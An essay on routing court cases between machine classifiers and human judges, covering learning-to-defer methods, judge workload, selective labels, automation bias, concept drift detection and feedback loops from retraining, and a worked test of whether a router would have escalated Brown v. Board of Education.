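Only the loss of whoever decides the case counts. The router therefore does best by escalating whenever the judge's expected loss, including the review, is below the machine's:

P(m ≠ y | x) + c < P(h(x) ≠ y | x)

This rule is simple, but it's hard to train a model directly on the joint loss. Training reduces the loss in small steps, but a small adjustment usually changes no answers and only occasionally flips one, so counting errors doesn't show which way to step. Engineers need a substitute loss that changes smoothly and still leads to the same decisions.

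Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found one by treating "send to the judge" as an extra answer, next to "tenant wins" and "tenant loses". The model gives each answer a share, q, and the shares add up to 1. Leaving out the cost of review, the loss on one case is:

−log q(correct outcome) − [1 if m = y] × log q(judge)

The first term rewards the model for choosing the correct outcome. The second rewards it for choosing the judge, but only in cases the judge got right. Suppose a tenant whose lease has a handwritten promise to repair has a 70% chance of losing, and a judge has a 90% chance of being right. The loss is lowest when the shares are in the ratio 70 : 30 : 90, or about 0.37 for "tenant loses", 0.16 for "tenant wins" and 0.47 for "judge". The largest share is for "judge", so the case goes to the judge, as the ideal rule requires.

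Mozannar and Sontag proved that this works in general, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Training both parts together also helps a model of limited capacity. If judges handle handwritten leases well, the model doesn't need to learn them and can use its capacity for disputes where judges are weaker.

### When judges run out of time

Suppose a court has 100 pending cases of each of four types and knows these figures from old cases:

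| Type of case | Machine wrong | Judge wrong | Errors avoided by 100 reviews | Minutes per review | Errors avoided in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting accounts of a fall | 40% | 38% | 2 | 60 | 2 |
| Handwritten promise to repair | 30% | 10% | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Fall in a shared hallway | 20% | 5% | 15 | 20 | 45 |
| Ordinary broken stair | 3% | 3% | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The machine is wrong most often about the conflicting accounts, so a router based on confidence alone would send those cases to judges first. But judges are wrong about them nearly as often. If each review counts as 0.05 of an error, the expected loss is 0.43 for a judge and 0.40 for the machine, so these cases stay with the machine. The handwritten promises go to judges because the expected loss is 0.15 for a judge and 0.30 for the machine, as do the hallway falls, where it is 0.10 and 0.20.

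Now suppose the judges have only 100 hours. If the system chose cases by confidence, the judges would spend all their time on the conflicting accounts and avoid 2 errors. If it chose the type where each review avoids the most errors, they would spend it on the handwritten promises and avoid 20. But reviewing hallway cases avoids more errors per hour because each one is quick. The judges could review all 100 of them in about 33 hours, use the remaining time on 66 handwritten promises, and avoid about 28 errors in total. The best order therefore depends on the judge's time as well as on both error rates.

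Under this solution, judges review 66 of the 100 handwritten promises and the machine decides the other 34. If the files were identical, only a lottery could divide them. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) shows that when the share of cases humans review is capped, finding the best rule without randomness is NP-hard, which means that no known fast method works for every large problem. Without randomness, each group of identical cases must go to the judges whole or not at all, so the rule has to find the best combination of groups that fits under the cap. A lottery removes this difficulty because it can split a group, but a tenant may not accept that chance sent her neighbour's case to a judge and hers to a machine.

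In practice, each person can also handle only so many cases a day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) notes that work balanced over a month can still be uneven from day to day, and it sets a separate maximum for every expert in every batch of cases.

If cases can wait for review, each escalation also delays the cases behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for a language model that can pass cases to a queue for expert review, and shows that it should escalate fewer cases as the queue grows. The main simulations assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to a review, and 0.03 per round to each waiting case. With those penalties, a case should not be escalated if the model is more than about 69% likely to be right, even when the queue is empty. A court that followed such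 a policy would send some tenants' cases to a judge in a quiet week but leave identical cases to the model in a busy one.

### More experts, more information and tired experts

A court has many judges with different strengths, and a router can also choose among them. The usual training method needs every expert's answer to every training case, so all the court's judges would have to decide the same old disputes. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) ask at most one expert about each case, and ask more often where the routing rules still under consideration disagree. Their method matched the usual one's accuracy with less than 40% as many expert queries.

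The router can also decide what information the expert gets. Suppose one judge is wrong in 20% of repair disputes with or without a building inspector's report. Another is wrong in 25% without the report and 10% with it. If obtaining the report counts as 0.05 of an error, the second judge with the report is the best choice, with a total of 0.15 (0.10 plus 0.05). *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to choose the expert and the information together, before seeing the information. In tests on checking factual claims and detecting fraud, the system had the lowest average loss at every penalty tried for obtaining information. However, the gains were small (0.576 compared with 0.584 in one claim-checking test), and all the "experts" were computer models.

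Sometimes it is a mistake to hand the whole decision to a human. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes problems where the right answer depends on two facts, one that the machine handles well and one that only the human can find out. In a rent dispute, these might be the amount of arrears, which is complicated to calculate, and whether a witness is honest. The judge may get the calculation wrong and the machine can't assess the witness, so the system does better by asking the judge about the witness and calculating the arrears itself.

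People also get better and worse over time. In one study of 197 radiologists, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, which cites that study, presents a router that takes account of the time and the expert's recent record. The team tested it on three tasks with simulated experts:

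| Task | How the expert changes | Ordinary learning to defer | With time and recent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs | Follows a real annotator whose accuracy fell sharply | 90.4% correct | 93.7% correct |
| Reading chest X-rays | Tires during each working day | AUROC 0.792 | AUROC 0.836 |
| Detecting hate speech | Declines steadily | 90.7% correct | 92.1% correct |

Replaying the annotators' real answers on the photographs gave similar gains. Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of decline, since withholding the expert's recent record lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. This feedback mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern.

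### Who decides what the correct answer is?

All these methods score the machine and the human against a correct answer, y, that neither of them controls. Bail decisions come close to having one, because a released defendant either returns to court or doesn't. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) focus their review of AI in judging on predictions like this one, partly for this reason, and note that the legal correctness of an opinion is intrinsically hard to measure.

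A court could define the correct answer as whatever the judge decides. The judge would then never be wrong, so the judge's loss would be the same in every case. Madras and colleagues proved that when this loss is constant, learning to defer is equivalent to abstaining based on the system's own confidence.

Another option is to have several lawyers vote. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, did this for debt cases in Los Angeles that the creditor won because the debtor never responded. Three law students checked each file against a list of legal requirements, such as whether the papers show who has owned the debt, and the majority answer was treated as correct. This is reasonable for a checklist, on which pairs of students agreed at least 88% of the time. But several judges at the Los Angeles court are considering a stricter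 reading of the rules on hearsay (second-hand evidence). If they adopt it, some of the answers treated as correct could become wrong without any change to the files.

Agreement among experts can also stand in for a correct answer. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests learning from cases where human decision-makers are consistent, provided the consistency comes from expertise. Judges are very consistent about broken stairs because precedent binds them, so their agreement is little evidence of whether the rule is good. Agreement among machines would be no better as evidence. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagree much more than language models do about how to fill gaps in the law.

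The problem is worst for a judge who can change the rule, because her own vote helps to make the law she is scored against. Suppose two judges of the highest court are asked how they would decide 100 old broken-stair cases that the tenants lost. One would follow the precedent every time and score 100, while the other would overrule it every time and score zero, so the router learns never to send her these cases. If she later persuades her colleagues to overrule the precedent, the correct answers are reversed and so are the two scores.

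A router that tracks changes in experts could make this worse. Mou and colleagues assume that the right answers stay fixed while the expert changes. If a judge began to rule for tenants because she decided the precedent was wrong, their method would record a decline in accuracy, just as it would if she were making mistakes from tiredness, and would send her fewer cases.

Counting departures from precedent as errors is fairer when a trial judge makes them, because trial judges can't overrule a higher court. Even so, a higher court may later agree with the trial judge.

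### Missed cases leave no trace

Once the router is running, the court faces a difficulty that *The Selective Labels Problem* describes in bail decisions. We can observe whether a defendant returns to court only if a judge releases him. The data therefore cover only the defendants judges released, who may differ from those in jail in ways the files don't record.

In an automated court, human judges decide only the escalated cases. Suppose the router escalates 100 of 1,000 cases, and in five of them the judge finds good reason to question the rule. The other 900 might contain no such cases or fifty, and the court's records would look the same. The court can work out how many escalations were worthwhile, but not how many important cases it missed. If the broken-stair tenant loses before the machine and doesn't appeal, her case becomes another example of the old rule.

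Bail records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study that addressed this problem by using the random assignment of defendants to judges who differed in leniency. The more lenient judges released some people of the kind that stricter judges jailed, which helped to show what such people do when free. An automated court with one router and one threshold can't make this comparison because it has no second, more lenient router.

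The standard statistical correction gives extra weight to types of cases that people rarely see. It can't work for cases that had no chance of reaching a person. Random checks would give every case some chance. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections often fail even when the files record everything that matters.

The gap can also widen on its own. If a judge happens to confirm the machine's first few broken-stair decisions, the router may rate the machine as reliable on such cases and stop escalating them. It then gets no more evidence to correct that rating. Saketos and colleagues saw this failure in simulations. Their remedy is to assume that the machine is less reliable than it looks until enough reviews suggest otherwise. But they also assume that its reliability never changes. If a change in the law alters that reliability,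 a router that has already gathered enough evidence is unlikely to start escalating these cases again.

### What judges do with a machine's suggestion

Learning to defer also loses its point if judges simply accept the machine's draft or recommendation, a tendency known as automation bias.

Studies of bail and sentencing show little sign of this so far. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the first randomised trial in a real court, judges followed a risk-scoring tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and their decisions were not significantly better or worse than those of judges without it. Other studies found that judges often overrode such tools, and in one the tool's influence declined over time. Overriding isn't always wise. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, but the weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which didn't predict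 much.

These results may understate the problem for an automated court. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who become more responsive to recommendations as they see them in more cases. If judges behave this way, they will rely on advice less in a trial that attaches it to only some files than in a court that attaches it to all of them. A risk score is also easier to disregard than a finished opinion. R Street's *Due Processing* reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out made-up quotations and misstated case outcomes. It attributes these errors to automation bias.

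*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), the largest experiment with generative AI in courts, is more encouraging. It randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training in its use, the assistant with only a general course on technology and law, or the course alone. In a district with a typical share of judges in the first group, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly. The specific training led judges to use the assistant about four times as much as the general course did, and shifted that use from open-ended legal questions towards tasks such as improving a text. Appeal rates are a reasonable check for ordinary mistakes, but they might not reveal that a judge had stopped questioning a bad precedent.

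It also helps if people can check the machine's work. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that backs each recommendation with quotations from the case file. In a test with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement.

Lack of time may be a bigger problem than too much trust. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each of these debt cases, checking more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. The students who produced the correct answers took 14 minutes. Of 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and another 10% should have resulted in a smaller award. A router that used a careful reader's error rate would overestimate how accurately the attorneys can review a case in four minutes, and every extra case it escalated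 would leave them less time for the rest.

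## What happens when the law changes but the cases look the same?

Every method described so far learns from past decisions. Such a method can fail because new kinds of cases arrive, or because the same kinds of cases now have different answers. Software can often detect new kinds of cases by comparing incoming files with old ones, but this comparison can't detect changed answers if the files stay the same.

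### Two kinds of change

Let x again be a case file, and let y now be the correct outcome under the law on the day of the decision. P(x) describes how common each kind of file is, and P(y | x) is the chance that each outcome is correct for a given file.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) doesn't. If houseboat rentals become popular, a court will hear more cases about falls from gangways, but the law on gangways stays the same. In concept drift, P(y | x) changes. If the highest court overrules the broken-stair rule, a tenant's chance of winning might go from 3% to 97%, even though the leases, stairs and injuries are the same.

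Researchers don't use these terms consistently. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, also calls a change in P(x) "virtual drift" and a change in P(y | x) "real drift". *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that much of the literature calls any change over time "concept drift".

A classifier can become less accurate because the law changes or because the mix of cases changes. Suppose a classifier is wrong in 3% of ordinary broken-stair cases and 20% of shared-hallway cases. If the caseload goes from 90% stairs and 10% hallways to half of each, the overall error rate rises from 4.7% to 11.5%, even though the law hasn't changed. So a drop in accuracy over time doesn't show that the law has changed.

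### Why the files can't reveal a new rule

In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court allowed racial segregation if the separate facilities were equal. The Court rejected that doctrine for public schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954). If a Black pupil had filed a complaint about a segregated school whose buildings, books and teachers were as good as those of the white school, a court following *Plessy* would have rejected it in 1950. A court following *Brown* would have had to accept the same complaint, word for word, in 1955.

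A test that looks only at incoming files takes a batch of them, x₁ to xₙ, and either raises an alarm or doesn't. If P(x) stays the same, the batch comes from the same distribution whether or not the law has changed, so:

P(alarm | law changed) = P(alarm | law unchanged)

When the law changes but the case files look the same, a test that sees only the files and has a 5% false-alarm rate will catch 5% of real changes, which is no better than raising the alarm at random 5% of the time. Collecting more files doesn't help, and neither does monitoring a fixed classifier's confidence or a file's distance from past cases, because both depend only on the files. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) also states that, without correct answers to compare against, a detector can find drift only if it also changes the distribution of inputs, P(x).

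Sethi and Kantardzic, in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), propose tracking changes in P(y | x) indirectly, without correct answers. Sethi and Kantardzic acknowledge that this is an approximation, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). The method can work only when a change in the right answers also affects the files.

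A change in the law often affects the case files too. More people sue once they have a chance of winning, and their lawyers cite the new precedent. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) recommends treating a shift in the inputs as an early sign of concept drift when correct answers arrive late. But *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) warns that the two don't always occur together, and that their severity doesn't always correlate.

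These signs also appear too late to identify the case that changes the rule. For example, no complaint could cite *Brown* until the Supreme Court had decided it.

### Watching the error rate

Other detectors compare the machine's answers with correct ones and monitor the error rate. One of the best known is DDM (Drift Detection Method). After n cases with an error rate of p, the statistical uncertainty in p is:

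s = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

DDM records p and s from when p + s was lowest. It signals drift when the current p + s rises above the recorded p plus three times the recorded s.

Suppose the machine was wrong in 30 of its first 1,000 broken-stair cases, and p + s was lowest at that point. Then p is 0.03, s is about 0.0054, and the alarm level is about 0.0462. The highest court then overturns the rule. Judges decide each new case for the tenant, while the machine keeps predicting that the tenant will lose. After ten such cases, p + s is 0.0457. The eleventh raises it to 0.0468, which sets off the alarm.

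Eleven cases is quick, but a judge has to decide each of them. *STUDD* (2021) notes that in many real settings correct answers arrive too late, if at all, and proposes a detector that doesn't need them. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes a compromise in which people supply answers for only some cases. If judges hear a random 1% of broken-stair cases, it will take about 1,100 cases to get eleven human decisions. If the machine decides every case, the alarm never goes off because there are no judges' decisions to check it against, and the same gap in the evidence causes the selective labels problem.

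*JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a public website that shows how such monitoring can work while humans still decide every case. Its system predicts judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and the site displays the predictions next to the actual decisions. The legal-technology research project COHUBICOL quotes the site's claim that "every month it learns from its mistakes". The system can learn this way only because the Court's judges keep deciding the cases.

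A supreme court announces when it overrules a precedent, so courts don't need a statistical test to detect it. Error-rate detectors are more useful for gradual, unannounced changes, such as landlords getting less and less time to repair a boiler. A court can use them to detect that its automated decision-maker is out of date, but only after human judges have started to decide differently.

### Three periods of Ukrainian decisions

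*Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured how well models trained on decisions from one period predict decisions from another. The study used about 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from three periods: 2008–2013, before the war; 2014–2021, after Russia annexed Crimea; and 2022–2026, after the full-scale invasion. The models read the facts section of each decision and predicted whether the court granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it.

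Ovcharov tested four versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, in two sizes, each with and without extra training on legal text. Ovcharov trained each version on cases from one period and tested it on cases from all three. The scores below are macro-F1 scores out of 100 for the larger general model, and they give the three outcomes equal weight.

| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
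|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 41.0 |
| 2014–2021 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 51.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 59.1 |

The score of the model trained on the oldest decisions fell 27.2 points, from 68.2 on its own period to 41.0 on the newest. The smaller general model's score fell 20.3 points. The two models with extra legal training dropped only 11 to 12 points, but they started from much lower scores.

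Part of the 27.2-point loss is because the newest cases are harder to predict, since even the model trained on them scored only 59.1. On those cases, using the oldest training data instead of the newest lowered the score by 18.1 points. This loss is still large, and it is probably a better measure of the effect of the training data's age.

Transfer backwards in time was much better. The model trained on 2022–2026 scored 68.6 on the oldest cases, about the same as the model trained on the oldest period. Ovcharov attributes this to new statutes and concepts joining the old ones without replacing them, so recent decisions still contain most of the older law. This is plausible for statutes that add to existing law, but it fits badly when a court overrules earlier law. A model trained only on decisions after *Brown* would get the equal-facilities complaint wrong if it came from 1950.

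A simple baseline that weights words by how often they appear beat all the neural models within each period, scoring 86.5, 83.7 and 69.3, while no neural model scored above 69 in any period. Ovcharov suggests that this is partly because the baseline reads the whole text, including phrases that reveal the outcome, whereas the neural models read only the first 512 tokens and break Ukrainian legal words into many pieces. If so, the baseline's high scores are partly due to leakage, a common problem in research on predicting judgments. The baseline also declined over time, losing 27.9 points between the oldest and newest periods.

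Despite its title, the study can't separate concept drift from covariate shift. The war closed courts in occupied areas, changed procedure and brought different disputes, so both P(x) and P(y | x) probably changed. The mix of outcomes changed too, with dismissals rising from about 22% of the oldest sample to a third of each later one. The smaller general model's score also fell most on dismissals. Ovcharov partly blames new legal concepts such as criminal charges for collaboration, but the data contains only civil and commercial cases.

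Ovcharov's *Temporal Decay of Co-Citation Predictability* (2026) examined which statutes Ukrainian courts cite together. Over 12 years, these citation patterns became 33–47% less useful for finding relevant statutes, with most of the decline before 2020. The contexts in which courts cited civil procedure changed about twice as fast as those for criminal law. A court might therefore need to retrain its system more often for some areas of law than for others.

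### Other courts

Research on the European Court of Human Rights also finds that later cases are harder to predict. In *PILOT*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a standard language model to predict which articles of the Convention a state had violated. Its F1 score was 0.796 when cases were randomly divided between training and testing, but 0.677 when it trained on earlier cases and predicted later ones. Their own system, which looks up similar precedents, gives older ones less weight and adjusts its prediction for the date, scored 0.715 on the later cases, recovering about a third of the loss.

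Legal change may not account for all of that loss. A random split can put complaints about the same prison or conflict in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier.

In *ChronosLex*, Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) trained one model on the older half of the Court's cases and another on the newer half, to control for the amount of data. Tested on later cases, the model trained on the newer half scored 64.5 at predicting violations, compared with 62.9 for the model trained on the older half. At predicting which violations the applicant had alleged, they scored 75.0 and 70.5. A model trained on both halves scored higher on both tasks, at 67.0 and 75.3, so the older cases were still useful for training.

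*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, by Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, reports the sharpest drop. One of their models scored 0.92 on the European Court's 2019 judgments and 0.56 on those from 2020, even though its training data had grown. The team checked the length of the cases, their vocabulary and the mix of countries, but found nothing unusual and could not explain the drop.

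This looks like a change in P(y | x) with no change in P(x), but a change in how the Court wrote up the facts, or a fault in the data, seems at least as likely. In the same study, the team also predicted the outcomes of the same cases from summaries that the Court had written before deciding them, and those scores fell only from 0.64 to 0.60. An abrupt change in the law would probably have lowered them further. A court that saw only the drop from 0.92 to 0.56 wouldn't know whether to retrain its model or repair its data.

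Systems that look up precedents have a related weakness. *ECtHR-PCR* (Santosh, Haddad and Grabmair, 2024) tested whether software could find the precedents that the European Court later cited, given only the facts of a new case. The best neural system placed 67% of the cited cases among its top 1,000 results, compared with 60% for a standard word-matching method. But between 2018 and 2022, the neural systems got worse by more than word matching did, because later judgments increasingly cited cases that were not in their training data. A router that depended on such a system could miss the recent precedent that changed the rule.

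The best-known accuracy figure for predicting US Supreme Court decisions is about 70%, from a study by Katz and others that Medvedeva and colleagues cite. The predictions were based on details that experts had coded by hand instead of the text. The figure is an average over almost two centuries, so it doesn't show how quickly a model trained on one era would fail in the next.

### Changing the law and keeping the case

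Santosh and colleagues note in *ChronosLex* that researchers would need several nearly identical cases with different outcomes to isolate concept drift in the European Court's data. Such cases are hard to find. Experimenters can get closer to isolating drift by keeping a case the same and changing the law they show the model.

In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) studied how amendments to Thai statutes affect models' answers to legal questions. They found that 50.7% of 156,650 decisions from four courts cited at least one provision that has since been amended or repealed. They then gave 13 models questions from real cases, once with the statute in force at the time and once with the current text. Using the wrong version lowered scores by 0.45 points out of 10 when an amendment had changed the rule, but did not lower them when it had changed only the wording.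 A system that flagged every case involving an amended statute would therefore send judges many cases whose answers had not changed.

*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five judgment-prediction models on 31 types of statutory change, such as a wider definition of who can commit an offence. The models were reliable when a revision should have left the outcome unchanged, but performed poorly when it should have changed the outcome. They also did worse when a case described the relevant fact indirectly, which suggests that they relied on matching keywords.

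The changes above were to statutes. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) includes Korean cases in which a court reversed its own precedent. In one task, a model read a summary of a judgment and a description of a later legal change, then chose from four options when the events and trial must have happened for a court to reach a similar result. For judgments made under the old law, GPT-5 was right 5% of the time with minimal reasoning and 43% with slightly more. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 20% to 72%. Current models with longer reasoning would probably do much better.

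After an announced change in the law, a court could re-sort its pending cases by giving such a model the new judgment and asking which cases the judgment affects. This handles outdated training data fairly well, but it works only after the law has changed.

### Retraining on the machine's own decisions

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent decisions. Ovcharov trained the larger general model on the three Ukrainian periods in date order. Its score rose by 19.0 points on the newest cases and slightly on the oldest. When trained in the reverse order, it lost 12.2 points on the newest cases. These results come from only one or two runs each, and Ovcharov did not compare them with a model trained on all three periods mixed together. *ChronosLex* made that comparison on the European Court's cases, and training in date order alone did slightly worse than mixing. Letting the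 model revisit older cases as it learned helped it predict violations, but not allegations.

Retraining worked in Ukraine because judges had made the new decisions. Crootof noted that once machines settle most disputes, they also make most of the new decisions.

In the broken-stair example, the model starts with 1,000 human decisions, of which tenants lost 970, and it decides against every new tenant. Suppose 1,000 such cases arrive each year and the court adds the results to the training data:

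| Years of automation | Decisions in the training data | Tenant lost | Model's score for "tenant loses" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 970 | 0.970 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,970 | 0.985 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 4,970 | 0.994 |
| 9 | 10,000 | 9,970 | 0.997 |

The model becomes more confident even though no judge has considered the rule again. After one year, the court might become more cautious and send any case with more than a 2% chance of error to a judge. At the start, that limit would have sent every broken-stair case to a judge, but the apparent chance of error is now 1.5%, so the machine decides them all. An error-rate detector that treated the machine's decisions as correct would report no errors.

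A few human decisions don't break the loop if the court mixes them with the machine's decisions. Suppose judges have begun to doubt the rule and would now find for 30% of these tenants. They hear 20 of the first year's 1,000 cases, and six tenants win. The machine rejects the other 980. Together with the 1,000 earlier cases, tenants have now lost 1,964 of 2,000, so the model's score still rises from 0.970 to 0.982. If the court retrained only on that year's 20 human decisions, the score would be 0.70, and the next broken-stair cases would go to judges.

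The court therefore has to record who decided each case and which judges saw the machine's draft before deciding, because a judge's quick approval of a draft is weak evidence of how that judge would have decided alone. It also has to keep the machine's decisions out of the training data or give them very little weight. Twenty cases is a small sample, but it is enough to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 3% one.

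## Would a detector have flagged Brown v. Board and other landmark cases?

*Brown v. Board of Education* is a useful test for these methods because enough records survive to reconstruct the information a router would have had at each stage. The suit that gave the decision its name came from Topeka, Kansas, and the Supreme Court decided it together with suits from South Carolina, Virginia and Delaware. The Legal Defense Fund, whose lawyers argued the case, has the pleadings, testimony and findings in its online archive as *Brown v. Board of Education Transcript of Record* (1951).

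### The Kansas file

In February 1951 a group of Black parents sued the Topeka school board in federal court. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Parents Challenge Racial Segregation in Topeka Public Schools*, their first complaint stressed practical burdens such as long and hazardous journeys to school. A month later, the parents amended it to say that their children had to travel up to two miles to all-Black schools that offered them a worse education. They asked the court to strike down the Kansas statute that let larger cities run separate elementary schools.

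At first, the parents did not explicitly argue that separate schools would be unequal even if they were equally good. They added that claim on 29 May, after the board complained that their paragraph about inferior schools was too vague and the court gave them five days to rewrite it. The new paragraph lists buildings, curricula and teaching, then adds that segregation "in and of itself constitutes an inferiority in educational opportunity". A router that sorted the case only on the day it arrived would have missed the claim on which the Supreme Court eventually ruled.

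At a conference shortly before the trial, Judge Walter Huxman asked the parents' lawyers why they wanted about nine expert witnesses. Within a few questions, he established that their main argument was against segregation itself, even if the schools were equal. A router can't question lawyers this way unless someone designs it to.

On 3 August 1951, the US District Court for the District of Kansas ruled for the board in *Brown v. Board of Education of Topeka*. Its three judges found that the Black and white schools had comparable buildings, courses and teachers, and that Black children had to travel further but got free transport. They also found that segregation harmed Black children, especially when the law required or approved it, by making them feel inferior and so less motivated to learn. But *Plessy* still bound them, as did *Gong Lum v. Rice* (1927), in which the Supreme Court had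 let Mississippi send a girl of Chinese descent to a school for Black children.

### Confidence, distance and disagreement

A classifier's confidence would have depended on what it had learned from earlier cases. *Related Cases*, from the National Park Service, describes twelve Kansas suits over school segregation between 1881 and 1949, and Black families won nine of them. A crude model trained on those suits might have predicted that the parents in Brown would win. But the families mostly won because a city had no statutory power to segregate, or because the dispute concerned older pupils. Topeka did have that power for the first six grades, and families had lost both earlier suits over its elementary schools. A better model would have learned these distinctions and been confident that the board would win.

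The parents' lawyers had also cited, in one paragraph, a statute that applied only to smaller cities, where families had usually won. They corrected the citation just before the trial. This clerical error might have lowered the router's confidence and sent the case to a judge for a reason unrelated to the Constitution.

Almost all earlier decisions on the constitutional question favored segregation. The majority in *Briggs v. Elliott*, the South Carolina suit, listed 19 decisions in support of school segregation laws and could find none that held them unconstitutional (the opinion is in the National Park Service's *Court Decisions*), though an obscure county court in Pennsylvania had done so in the nineteenth century. If something has not happened in n attempts, a simple estimate of its chance of happening next time is 1/(n + 2), which gives the parents a 1/21, or about 5%, chance of winning.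 If an error is ten times as bad as a judge's review, Chow's rule sends a case to a judge only when the chance of error is above 10%, so this case stays with the machine. The machine's prediction would also have been correct, since the school board won in the district court.

A distance score would have found a close match for *Brown* from half a century earlier. In *Reynolds v. Board of Education* (1903), a Black father challenged the Topeka school board, later the defendant in *Brown*, for turning his son away from a white elementary school because of his colour. The Supreme Court of Kansas ruled against him. The sociologist Van Delinder (2001) describes the case as a precedent for keeping schools segregated in Topeka and other Kansas cities. *Brown*, filed in 1951, might have looked stranger compared with a federal court's usual cases, such as tax and bankruptcy, so the result depends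 partly on which past cases the engineers include.

Searching for expressions of doubt wouldn't have distinguished the two cases either. The judges in 1951 called the question of segregation itself "not free from difficulty", and the judges in 1903 used the same words about whether the legislature had accidentally repealed a statute.

Expected disagreement among judges would also have been low. All three Kansas judges signed the findings, and the Supreme Court was unanimous in *Gong Lum* and again in *Brown*. The South Carolina court split two to one, but only two days before the Kansas trial began.

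Learning to defer would have given no reason for a review either, because the machine and the judges would both have applied *Plessy*. The parents still lost, but the judges heard the expert witnesses and made the finding about harm that Chief Justice Earl Warren quoted in 1954, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Board of Education of Topeka*. Escalation was valuable in this case because it produced that record, which a bare prediction would not have done.

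### Signals outside the facts

By the time of the Kansas decision, there were several other signs that the rule was in trouble, and more appeared while the appeal was pending:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1950 | In *Sweatt v. Painter* and *McLaurin v. Oklahoma*, the Supreme Court rules for Black graduate students but declines to reconsider *Plessy* |
| 1950 | Parents file similar suits in South Carolina and Washington, D.C. |
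| February 1951 | The Topeka parents sue |
| 23 June 1951 | Judge Waring dissents in South Carolina |
| 3 August 1951 | The Kansas court rules for the board |
| March 1952 | A federal court in Virginia upholds segregation |
| August 1952 | Delaware's highest court confirms an order admitting Black pupils to white schools |
| September 1953 | The Topeka board votes to end segregation |
| May 1954 | The Supreme Court decides *Brown* |

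The graduate-school rulings were probably the best of these signals, but judges disagreed about what they meant. In *McLaurin*, the university had admitted a Black student but made him sit apart from his classmates, and the Supreme Court held that this handicapped his education. The Kansas judges found it "difficult to see why" the same reasoning would not apply to younger children. The South Carolina majority drew the opposite lesson from *Sweatt*, where the Supreme Court had been urged to overrule *Plessy* and had refused. Waring wrote that segregation is "per se inequality" and thought the two rulings had settled the matter.

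A router would have had to detect that the reasons for the new decisions were hard to reconcile with the old rule, which a list of recent citations would not show. A current language model could probably do this for a pair of opinions, but it would also find tension between many decisions that courts are content to leave alone.

The parallel suits are easier to detect. Lawyers from New York appeared in the Kansas case, and Huxman knew that one of them, Robert Carter, had just been in the South Carolina case. A router could look for the same lawyers making the same argument in several places. Here, that pattern reflected a planned campaign by the NAACP, the civil-rights organisation.

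The school board's change of mind was another strong hint, though it came two years after the trial. *The Limits of Good Faith* (2011) quotes a board member explaining that "segregation is not an American practice". A system that re-scored pending appeals could have used this, but one that looked only at the court file might have missed it.

I think a router with all this information would probably have escalated the Kansas case by August 1951. At filing, it would have had the graduate-school rulings, two parallel suits and a request to strike down a statute, which might have been enough. But it's easy to choose the right signals when we already know which case mattered. In the early 1970s, lawyers challenged the use of local property taxes to fund schools. They had a favourable ruling from California's highest court, parallel suits in other states and a victory before a three-judge court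 in Texas, but the Supreme Court rejected their claim by five votes to four in *San Antonio v. Rodriguez* (1973). Signals like these identify rules that are under serious attack, and some of those rules survive. Human judges should still hear such cases, so the main drawback of a sensitive router is the time they spend on weaker challenges.

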